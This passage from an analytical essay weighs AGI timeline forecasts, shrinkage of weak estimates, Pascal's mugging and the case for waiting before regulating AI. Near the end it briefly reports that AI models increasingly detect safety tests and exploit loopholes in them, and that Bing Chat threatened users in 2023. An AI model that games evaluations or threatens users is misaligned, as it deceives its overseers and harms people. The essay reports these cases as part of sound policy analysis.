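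| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

Both men moved their dates two to four years later during 2025, then moved them earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is reasonable to revise a forecast in response to evidence, and a forecaster who revises in both directions is less likely to be defending a fixed conclusion. But Lifland's median moved by almost thirty years between 2021 and 2025, so nobody should treat his current date as accurate to within a year or two.

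Other forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous unsolved math problems, but none did. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that about a 6% chance.

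The best-known model to err towards late dates is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which estimated when training an AI as capable as a brain would become affordable. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's grading quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI 2027 story. According to Alexander, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. She based that assumption largely on one paper about an easy task. A complicated model can therefore be badly wrong because of one parameter.

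Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* was a larger test that scored 421 people on their predictions about 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
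| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The group was too cautious about revenue and hacking and overestimated public concern. People with timelines before 2030 were about as accurate as people with later ones. Predicting next year's benchmark scores is therefore a poor test of whose timelines to trust, because much of the disagreement is about how a high score relates to real work. This is the evidence mismatch fergusq described, and a good forecasting record doesn't remove it.

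### Panels, surveys and platforms

Sceptics can point to experts who expect AGI much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

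Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel gave that an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI before 2039 and a 50% chance before 2050. Multiplying by 80% lowers these to roughly 20% and 40%. The conversion is rough because it combines group medians, but it makes the experts seem more sceptical about 2050, and more open to an early date, than the headline suggests.

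The definition is also demanding. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as that professional. An AI that automated most AI research but was mediocre at legal work would not qualify. A footnote to the same results describes the target differently, as an AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, and the two milestones could be reached years apart.

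The panel's short-term forecasts were cautious. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would record by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record could end the year close to the forecast only if progress nearly stopped. This is only a modest reason to suspect that the experts' longer-term forecasts are too cautious as well, because someone can underestimate progress on a benchmark and still be right that the benchmark is a poor guide to AGI.

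A median also hides how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. The wording of questions can lead to misinterpretation too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after critics found that it had misinterpreted a question about the panellists' future judgements, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post announcing the panel.

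A 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues is the clearest example of how wording affects forecasts. Karnofsky points out in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. The median date for when all occupations could be automated was about 2138, almost 80 years later, though the first achievement should lead quickly to the second. The researchers also expected machines to automate AI research in about 2104, even though it is one of the tasks covered by the 2061 forecast. Karnofsky concluded that they had not thought very hard about the questions. The researchers knew the field, but a survey whose answer can shift by almost 80 years with the wording can't settle whether AGI is ten or thirty years away.

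Metaculus avoids vague wording by listing tests. Its main AGI question requires a single system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, do well on sets of exam and programming questions, and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. fergusq worried that a system short of AGI might pass, but the tests could also exclude an AI that transformed science if it could not control a robot well enough to build the car. The site's date is therefore a forecast of when one system will pass all these tests. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that an aggregate forecast may also move just because different people are forecasting.

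### What interest rates can reveal

Investors lose money if their expectations are wrong, so their behaviour may be more informative than answers to a survey. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

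Their reasoning starts from a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + θg

In the equation r = ρ + θg, r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and ρ measures how much they prefer having things now rather than later, partly because they might die first. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or to kill them, so borrowers must offer higher interest to attract money. With θ at 1 and ρ at 1%, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Long-term real rates were far below that, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, in the next 30 years.

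The test is much better at detecting confidence in transformative AI than at detecting a moderate chance of it. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and investors think there is a 10% chance that by then they will be dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. They will pay about 10% less for the bond, which raises its yearly return by about 0.35 percentage points. Changes in government borrowing could easily hide an increase that small. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points and be much harder to miss. So low rates are evidence that investors as a whole were not close to Kokotajlo's view, but they are compatible with a 10% probability, which was enough to make the emergency plan in the earlier example worthwhile.

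Markets can also be wrong about AI. Someone who thinks interest rates are too low can bet on a rise, but may wait years to be paid and would gain nothing if AI killed them first. A few well-informed traders may therefore be unable to correct rates. People who fear that AI will take their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down. The 2023 analysis predates GPT-4 and nearly all the progress METR has measured, so it is poor evidence of what investors expect in late 2026.

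### Whether a late date also needs support

A 95% probability that AGI will not arrive within ten years is also a forecast. It has no better claim to be the default than a forecast of 50%, and the same checks apply to it. Such a forecast can be well supported. Davidson's formula gave AGI a probability of between 2.6% and 5.6% for the next ten years, before considering any evidence about how capable AI has become. To stay that low after considering the evidence, a sceptic has to argue that the measured trends are almost as likely if AGI is far away as if it is near. Some sceptics accept the obligation to be specific. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027, although "meaningfully" is open to interpretation.

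This symmetry has less force against someone who declines to forecast. titotal refused to offer a rival model because he expected it to be shaky too. He didn't need one to show that a particular argument for an early date was bad, just as a doctor can reject a contaminated blood test without knowing what is wrong with the patient. He most opposed people basing life decisions on such models. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and warned against actions that would go badly if the forecast were wrong.

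Readers asked which better model they should use instead. The question is reasonable, because they have to decide what to do whether or not they have a forecast. A government that turns down the emergency plan is behaving as though the probability were below 10%, even if no official has named a figure. Someone who says that nobody can know when AGI will come can't consistently plan as if it were certainly decades away.

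titotal's advice works best when an action is right across the whole range of credible forecasts. The expert panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and Lifland's January median implies 50% by 2035. Both are high enough for the emergency plan and too low for the halt to training, with its threshold of 80%, so a government choosing between those two measures would not need to decide which forecaster to believe. It would need to decide for a measure with a threshold of 35%.

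## How far to discount estimates that rest on weak evidence

Someone who estimates a 25% chance of AGI within ten years still has to decide how far to trust that figure and any estimate of what money spent on AI would achieve. One option is to set an evidence bar and throw out estimates that rest on poor studies. The main alternative is to keep every estimate but lower those with weak evidence. The commenter in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* who denied that there was a burden of proof preferred this alternative.

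### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even careful, unbiased estimates need lowering when people use them to choose between options. Suppose a donor ranks several charities, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The top-ranked charity is probably good, but its estimate is probably too high. If an excellent charity ranks halfway down the list because its estimate is too low, the donor doesn't learn of the mistake.

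*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. More options make the disappointment worse. With 30 such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.

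The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one needs less luck to get the highest estimate. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22, though the highest estimate still belongs to the best option 73% of the time.

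*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that people who choose the option with the highest estimate have not necessarily made a bad decision, but they are wrong to believe the estimate. In the three-option example, no other choice would have turned out better, but anyone who paid 0.5 for the option because they thought it was worth 0.85 has lost money. The curse therefore matters most when deciding whether the best option is worth its cost.

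### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

A decade before his essays on transformative AI, Karnofsky made a related argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He criticised donors who combine several rough guesses and treat the result as a charity's expected value. Some of these donors told him that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because saving humanity is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success is enough.

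In one of Karnofsky's examples, a person can rescue a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit. If that person makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, the raw estimate implies that they should let the child drown and fund the research instead. Karnofsky also worried that if donors follow raw estimates, a charity can attract money by choosing a cause with a high theoretical value and hiding the details that might show how little it achieves.

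Karnofsky thought that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars should rank above one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate used a method that gives this result. It in effect added ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average score of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. With the same method, the restaurant with three perfect reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews would score 4.70. Nobody had formally justified the number ten. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a higher number, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched.

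The philosopher Toby Ord replied that Karnofsky was really objecting to badly calculated expected values, and that maximising a correctly calculated one was not very controversial. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and now runs Anthropic, thought the objection went further. He argued that even if maximising expected value is the right goal, explicit calculations are so difficult that intuition and rules of thumb often come closer to achieving it.

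### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the true values of the projects a donor might fund follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. An estimate x is a project's true value v plus an error, and the errors follow another bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of e. Once the donor has seen x, the probability of each possible v is proportional to

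exp(−v²/2s²) × exp(−(x − v)²/2e²).

The left-hand factor is largest when v is zero, and the right-hand factor is largest when v equals the estimate. Their product is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak, where v/s² = (x − v)/e². Solving for v gives

v = x × s²/(s² + e²).

So the donor should multiply the estimate by the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and error variances. This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves the estimate towards the prior, and moves noisier estimates further. A prior centred on zero means that the average project achieves nothing and half of all projects do harm. A donor with a better opinion of the average project would shrink towards a higher value.

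| Standard deviation of the error, when the prior's is 1 | Share of the estimate that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% |

The January thread produced a rule of thumb that a cause ten times less certain should count a hundred times less. The rule works when the errors are much larger than the real differences between projects. For errors of 10 and 100, the shares of the estimates that remain after discounting differ by a factor of 99. But they differ by a factor of 51 for errors of 1 and 10, and by a factor of only 2 for errors of 0.1 and 1. Someone who applied the rule to two well-studied causes, with errors like those in the last pair, would undervalue the less certain one by a factor of about 50.

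titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, gives the same rule as an approximation, but adds that only the ratio of the two spreads matters. If estimates for AI projects have errors ten times as large as those for health programmes, and the projects' true values also vary ten times as much, both kinds of estimate deserve the same discount.

Much of the disagreement about AI spending could come from different beliefs about how widely the true values vary. People who think a few AI projects could change humanity's future believe they vary enormously. If fergusq is right that most AI interventions achieve little, the true values are probably close together, and a very high estimate is probably an error. Two people can therefore agree about how weak the evidence is and still apply very different discounts. Karnofsky had the same difficulty with a charity that treats children for worms.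 He didn't know whether to compare it with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities, and he had no reliable average for any of them.

### Discounting a probability

A weak forecast of AGI should also move towards the prior, but the prior is above zero. Davidson used the history of AI research to estimate an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Suppose someone starts with that estimate and then sees a model that gives 25% for the same date. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so it is natural to shrink the logarithm of the odds. If the model's error is as large as the spread of the prior, the forecast moves halfway back to the prior, to about 15%. If the error is twice as large, it moves four fifths of the way back, to about 10%.

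So even a heavy discount leaves the probability at about the 10% needed for the emergency plan in the earlier example, and whatever the discount, the probability stays far below the 80% needed for the halt to training. But discounting can still defeat a proposal without any rule that excludes weak evidence, because the damage that the proposal would prevent is also an estimate. If the government halves that estimate for the emergency plan from 10 units to 5, the threshold rises to 20%, and a 15% chance of AGI no longer justifies the plan.

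It is also a mistake to discount an estimate twice for the same weakness. Someone who started at 8% and reached 25% by multiplying the odds by a modest likelihood ratio has already allowed for weak evidence. Similarly, GiveWell multiplies the measured effect of deworming on later income by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from one experiment. titotal thinks a separate correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake, because the 0.13 already allows for the possibility that the trial's result was lucky.

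### An evidence bar compared with a discount

titotal tested the formula on 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors had a standard deviation of 50. In 10,000 simulations, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or roughly 25%. The formula's multiplier for these charities is 0.8, and applying it made the top estimate as likely to be too low as too high.

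He then made half the charities speculative. Their estimates had errors of 200, but their true effects were no better or worse on average. A speculative charity had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored every speculative charity saved nearly twice as many lives as one who followed the raw estimates.

That result is a strong argument for an evidence bar, but shrinkage did slightly better. With multipliers of 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, the donor chose a grounded charity 90% of the time and occasionally found a speculative one worth funding. The formula implies that the donor who shrinks saves only about 1% more lives than the donor with the bar, so in this case the bar works almost as well and is much simpler.

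The bar does more harm if the true effects of speculative projects vary more. Suppose those effects have a standard deviation of 400 lives and the errors in their estimates have one of 800. The multiplier is still 0.2, but the speculative charity with the highest estimate now saves about 310 lives on average, compared with about 155 for the grounded charity with the highest estimate. A donor with a bar would lose about half of the benefit. Poor evidence therefore justifies a bar only if the donor also has some reason to think that poorly studied projects are no more likely than the others to be exceptionally good.

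Later in the series, titotal showed that the curse is weaker when the estimates share their errors. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct. The curse is also weaker when a few charities are outstanding, because luck seldom raises a mediocre charity's estimate above theirs. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate is a poor substitute for shrinkage. With errors of 200 lives, the evaluators had to subtract about 350 lives from every estimate to make the top one accurate, although the best charity saved only about 200. The subtraction also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the speculative charities keep their unfair advantage.

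### Whether estimates of existential risk are far too high

In June 2026, titotal applied the same reasoning to existential threats and concluded that the highest estimate might be more than 50,000 times too high. In his model, a researcher examines 100 threats, each with a true probability of at least 1 in 10 million of destroying humanity. The number of threats above any given probability falls tenfold each time that probability rises tenfold. This pattern, a power law, also roughly describes the sizes of earthquakes and the death tolls of terrorist attacks.

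In titotal's simulation, a researcher's estimate of each threat's probability is the true probability multiplied by a random error. The estimate is within a factor of 100 of the truth about two thirds of the time. titotal based the size of the error on surveys in which experts' estimates of such risks differed by many orders of magnitude. Errors that large overwhelm the real differences between the threats, so the threat with the highest estimate is usually ranked first by mistake. In one run, the researcher gave the top threat a probability of 6.64% when the truth was 0.00002%. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

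With 10 threats instead of 100, the overestimate was still about a thousandfold. It also remained under most other changes, although titotal could remove it by combining several favourable assumptions. He warned that the real figure could be orders of magnitude higher or lower than 50,000 and that nobody could check the model against a record of extinctions. He still thought people should guard against these threats, since an engineered pandemic or a nuclear attack would be terrible even if most of humanity survived.

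Readers objected that the result follows from the parameters, and the arithmetic supports this. Under this power law, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about 1 in 1,000, so an estimate of 5% is almost certainly wrong before anyone considers the reasons for it. titotal answered with a milder version, in which the real threats differed more and the errors were smaller, and the top estimate was still more than 100 times too high. That makes the direction of the error more credible than its size. But in both versions the researcher learns nothing about a threat after the first estimate, whereas most people who worry about AI would say they have learned a lot from watching what the models can do.

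One reader argued that many people, including AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, independently concluded that AI is dangerous, so their errors should partly cancel out. titotal thought that the people who study existential risk had influenced one another too much for that. Under the formula, a single estimate with an error twice as large as the spread of the prior gets a weight of 0.2. The average of four such estimates gets 0.5 if they are independent, but if all four people took their view from the same book, the weight stays at 0.2.

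Another reader pointed out that the curse doesn't necessarily change which threat to work on. If all the estimates come from the same distribution and have errors of the same size, the same correction applies to each and their order doesn't change. The threat with the highest estimate is then still the best one to work on, even if that estimate is thousands of times too high.

The order can change when a list includes both grounded and speculative threats. titotal simulated 50 of each, with typical errors of a factor of 10 for the grounded threats and 100 for the speculative ones. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually about four times as dangerous. He noted that Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from AI at about 100 times that from nuclear war, a smaller gap than the illusory one in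 the simulation. Ord could accept the simulation and still rank AI first if he thought his estimate for AI was nearly as reliable as the one for nuclear war, or that AI was much more dangerous than a typical threat to begin with.

None of this shows that forecasts of early AGI are thousands of times too high. Someone with a prior of 8% can think a forecast of 25% is about three times too high, but they would need a far lower prior to think it 50,000 times too high. The simulation is more relevant to estimates of how much harm AGI would cause, and therefore of how much harm an action could avert. A proposal that is worthwhile only because it might save humanity is much more exposed to the curse than one that would pay for itself by preventing power cuts.

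### Whether any claim can demand money

fergusq's main objection to weighing weak evidence is that people would waste their resources considering every claim, including the creationist's. But life exists whether a designer made it or it evolved, so its existence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds. Someone who weighs evidence by its likelihood ratio can let it in without any effect on their decisions. They also don't have to investigate every claim they hear. If even a generous reading of a claim couldn't change what they do, they can ignore it, and this saves the effort that fergusq was worried about.

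The appeal to high stakes, which fergusq compared to Pascal's wager, is harder to answer. Its purest form is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people unless he is paid. However improbable the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Some people try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, but this only divides the stakes by 10,000, and the stranger can then name a number 10,000 times as large.

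Shrinking estimates toward a prior offers a better defence, as Karnofsky showed in GiveWell's post. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X on evidence so weak that the error also has a standard deviation of X. The formula reduces the claim to X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X when X is large. Exaggerating therefore makes the claim less persuasive, since raising it from 10 to a million lowers the adjusted estimate from about 0.1 to about a millionth.

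This works only if the error grows fast enough with the claim:

| Claimed value | Worth if the error equals the claim | Worth if the error is the claim's square root | Worth if the error is always 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 | 9,901 |

Exaggeration stops hurting the claimant when the error grows only as the square root of the claim, but it helps the claimant when the error stays the same. A donor should be suspicious of the right-hand column, where a claim of 1,000 is about 100 standard deviations from what the donor expected. Either the error is much larger than 10 or the prior is wrong. The formula doesn't show which, and a donor who trusts the claimant's account of how reliable the estimate is will give the money.

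The prior can also fail. In the comments on GiveWell's post, Ord objected that a bell curve is the wrong shape for the prior in such cases. Bell curves make values far outside past experience practically impossible, but such values sometimes occur. Some health programmes save as much money as they cost, for example, so the good they do per dollar has no upper limit. If an outcome ten times as large is a hundred times less probable, larger claims deserve less attention. But if it is only five times less probable, every tenfold increase in the claimed stakes doubles the expected value, even after the discount. Anyone with this second kind of prior needs another reason to refuse the stranger, such as a limit on how much any outcome can count.

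How much this failure matters for AI depends on the argument. Someone who wants all charitable money to go to AI because of a tiny chance of saving trillions of future people is relying on stakes that may be too large for any discount to offset, and fergusq's comparison is fair. A government that considers a modest emergency plan because it gives AGI a 15% chance within ten years is in a different position. That probability is about the same as rolling a six, and governments often deal with benefits of the size the plan offers.

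### When nobody can estimate the error

Shrinkage requires two numbers that a donor can't observe directly, the spread of true values and the spread of errors. titotal points out that the best way to estimate them would be to compare many past estimates with what the projects achieved. But the causes with such records are mostly ones where the uncertainty was small anyway. A company that repeatedly runs the same kind of test can estimate these numbers more easily. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a new shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing ones in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

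Without such a record, the discount can be little more than a guess. Suppose a speculative project claims to save 500 lives per million dollars, and the true effects of such projects average zero with a standard deviation of 100. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 100, the estimate shrinks to 250 lives. If the error's standard deviation is 1,000, it shrinks to about 5. A well-studied project that saves 200 lives for the same money is therefore worse than the speculative one if the error is small, but far better if it is large. fergusq's complaint about made-up numbers applies to sceptics' discounts as much as to advocates' estimates.

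The error in AGI forecasts is somewhat easier to estimate, because forecasters' past revisions, such as Lifland's, give some idea of how wrong they can be. Disagreement between experts is another guide, but the true error could be larger than the disagreement suggests, because experts may all share the same mistake.

A former GiveWell analyst has argued that corrections like Smith and Winkler's are often unrealistic for this reason, and that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. GiveWell replied that it had looked for a way to adjust its estimates for the optimizer's curse and found nothing promising, so it would keep examining its recommendations more deeply instead. According to titotal, GiveWell's fund for top charities supports only programmes backed by a large body of randomised trials. He approves of this restriction because it avoids most of the problem.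 The fund's donors may miss an excellent speculative project, but they don't have to decide whether a claim of 500 lives saved should count as 250 or as 5.

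## Whether to wait for better evidence

A government that doubts a forecast can wait, learn more, and act later if the danger turns out to be real. fergusq held that early findings justify further research and little else, which was in effect a case for waiting.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose short timelines have a probability of 20%, preparing for them costs 10 units, and being unprepared causes 100 units of harm if they turn out to be true. A government that never prepares has an expected loss of 20, and one that prepares now loses 10. A government that waits a year and then learns the answer has an 80% chance of spending nothing. Otherwise it spends the same 10 units and also suffers whatever harm it is by then too late to prevent.

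If late preparation still averts 90% of the loss, the government loses 10 + 10 = 20 units when timelines are short, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 20 = 4 units. If late preparation averts only half of the loss, the government loses 10 + 50 = 60 units, and the expected loss is 12. Waiting is much better than preparing now in the first case and slightly worse in the second. The two are equal when late preparation averts 60% of the loss.

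More generally, let p be the probability of short timelines, C the cost of preparing, L the loss from being unprepared, and a the share of that loss that late preparation averts. Waiting is better than preparing now if

p(C + (1 − a)L) < C.

| Probability of short timelines | Share of the loss that late preparation must avert to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 97.5% |

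The break-even share rises with the probability of short timelines because a government that will probably have to prepare anyway saves little by waiting. Two people who agree about every cost can therefore disagree about whether to wait because one puts that probability at 10% and the other at 50%.

If a study could settle the question today, the government in this example would pay for preparation only in the 20% of cases that need it. Its expected cost would fall from 10 to 2, so the study would be worth up to 8 units. Decision theorists call this the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out on average because of what people learn first. It is zero if the government would do the same thing whatever the study found.

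A year is unlikely to bring an answer that clear. Suppose it brings a warning 80% of the time if timelines are short and 20% of the time if they are not, a likelihood ratio of 4. A government that waits for the warning will sometimes prepare unnecessarily and sometimes fail to prepare when timelines are short. Even if late preparation averts 90% of the loss, waiting costs 8.8 units, compared with 4 if the answer were clear. Cases where timelines are short but no warning comes account for 4 of the 8.8 units. If the warning comes 70% of the time when timelines are short and 30% of the time when they are not, waiting costs 11.2 units, and the government should prepare now.

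The example also favors early preparation by assuming that it averts the whole loss. Officials who don't yet know what form the danger will take may prepare for the wrong thing. If early preparation averts only 80% of the loss, preparing now costs 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 units. If waiting a year gives a clear answer, waiting is better as long as late preparation averts more than 40% of the loss.

If a government waits a year for better evidence and still has no answer, the same reasoning may justify waiting another year, and then another, even though preparation prevents less harm the later it starts. A government that waits therefore needs to decide beforehand what date or finding will end the wait.

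### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" that fergusq and the commenter argued over is the same trade-off without numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the harm if AI capabilities leap suddenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes this passage in assessing what policymakers face.

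The wording changed a year later, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, and that some measures might even do harm. Entrenchment makes early action more expensive than in the example, where preparing costs 10 units once, because a bad law can go on costing money every year until somebody repeals it.

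In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, fergusq was alarmed that a prominent panel would write of "imminent" advances and "impending risk" in the 2025 passage while admitting that the evidence is limited. The objection to the wording is fair, because calling the risk "impending" assumes that stronger evidence would confirm the danger, when it might show that there is none. But the dilemma doesn't depend on those words, and the 2026 version uses neither.

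fergusq also argued that with enough evidence, nobody would doubt what to do. That is true, but people can know what to do with much less. If short timelines have a 20% probability and late preparation averts half of the loss, a government should prepare now even though the claim is probably false.

A more serious weakness is that the dilemma fits almost any technology that people fear. It describes two possible mistakes without indicating which is worse, and neither edition recommends particular policies. To choose, policymakers need some idea of what they would learn by waiting another year.

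Evidence about some risks can improve a good deal in a year. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. But they also found that pre-release safety testing had become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. As models become more capable, the evidence that matters most may become harder to interpret.

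Striking evidence can also leave the main question open. Just before the 2025 edition came out, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio, who until recently had believed this was out of reach, added a note saying that AI progress might stay fast or even accelerate. But there was no public information yet about what o3 could do outside tests.

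### How a high bar can keep evidence from appearing

In the waiting example, evidence arrives by itself. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that it often doesn't, and that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can make the evidence harder to gather. Companies hold much of this evidence and have no duty to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it. Lawyers also warn companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Waiting may therefore not give a government the proof it wants, because companies may have no reason to record it.

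Casper and colleagues find that in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted biased research and insisted that there was too little evidence to act. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

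Scientists predicted ozone depletion and global warming before anyone had detected them, and the predictions led people to look for them. Someone who refused to consider predictions would have had less reason to collect the measurements. fergusq avoids this mistake by making an exception for research, which allows an unproven claim to justify a study.

These cases are weaker evidence against waiting in general, because the warnings in all of them turned out to be right. Judging how well a demand for proof works also requires counting the false alarms and the early rules that did harm. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give two examples of such rules. They think that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution, and that personal computers made a 1992 American law on home recording mostly obsolete almost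 immediately. The tobacco companies' bad faith in asking for more evidence also proves little, because the same request may be reasonable when it comes from someone with no financial stake.

fergusq's answer that AI research is already well funded leaves out who does the research. Casper and colleagues point out that much of it comes from the companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers, in which values to do with performance far outnumbered those to do with ethics and users' rights. This doesn't make the findings false, but it affects which questions researchers ask.

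Funding also can't give researchers access to evidence that a company withholds. Another grant to METR would not have made Anthropic disclose the evidence it redacted from METR's study of the company's research, but a law could have. So although fergusq's answer is a good reason for donors not to fund more AI research in general, it is a poor reason for a parliament not to require disclosure.

### Acting in part while waiting

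Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

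The waiting example shows how much such rules could be worth. Suppose disclosure made the year's warning more reliable, so that it came 80% of the time when timelines are short and 20% of the time when they are not, instead of 70% and 30%. With the weaker warning, the best option is to prepare now, which costs 10 units. With the stronger one, waiting is better and costs 8.8. Disclosure would therefore be worth up to 1.2 units, even with only a 20% probability of short timelines. However, few of the 15 measures would reveal much about when AGI will arrive. Reports on computing power might help, but most of the others would show how dangerous existing models are and how well companies control them.

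Companies may worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That answers the objection that disclosure makes further regulation inevitable, but officials can also overreact to an alarming report.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues criticise the call for evidence-based AI policy by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, but those researchers asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Similarly, fergusq wanted more evidence mainly before drastic action.

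Disclosure improves the warning, while building up a government's abilities makes a late response more effective. Winter and Bullock recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while governments hire experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and acquire flexible legal powers. They argue that this takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. If this work let late preparation avert 90% of the loss instead of 50%, waiting for a clear answer would cost 4 units instead of 12. The cost of the government's best option would fall from 10 units to 4, so the work would be worth up to 6 units.

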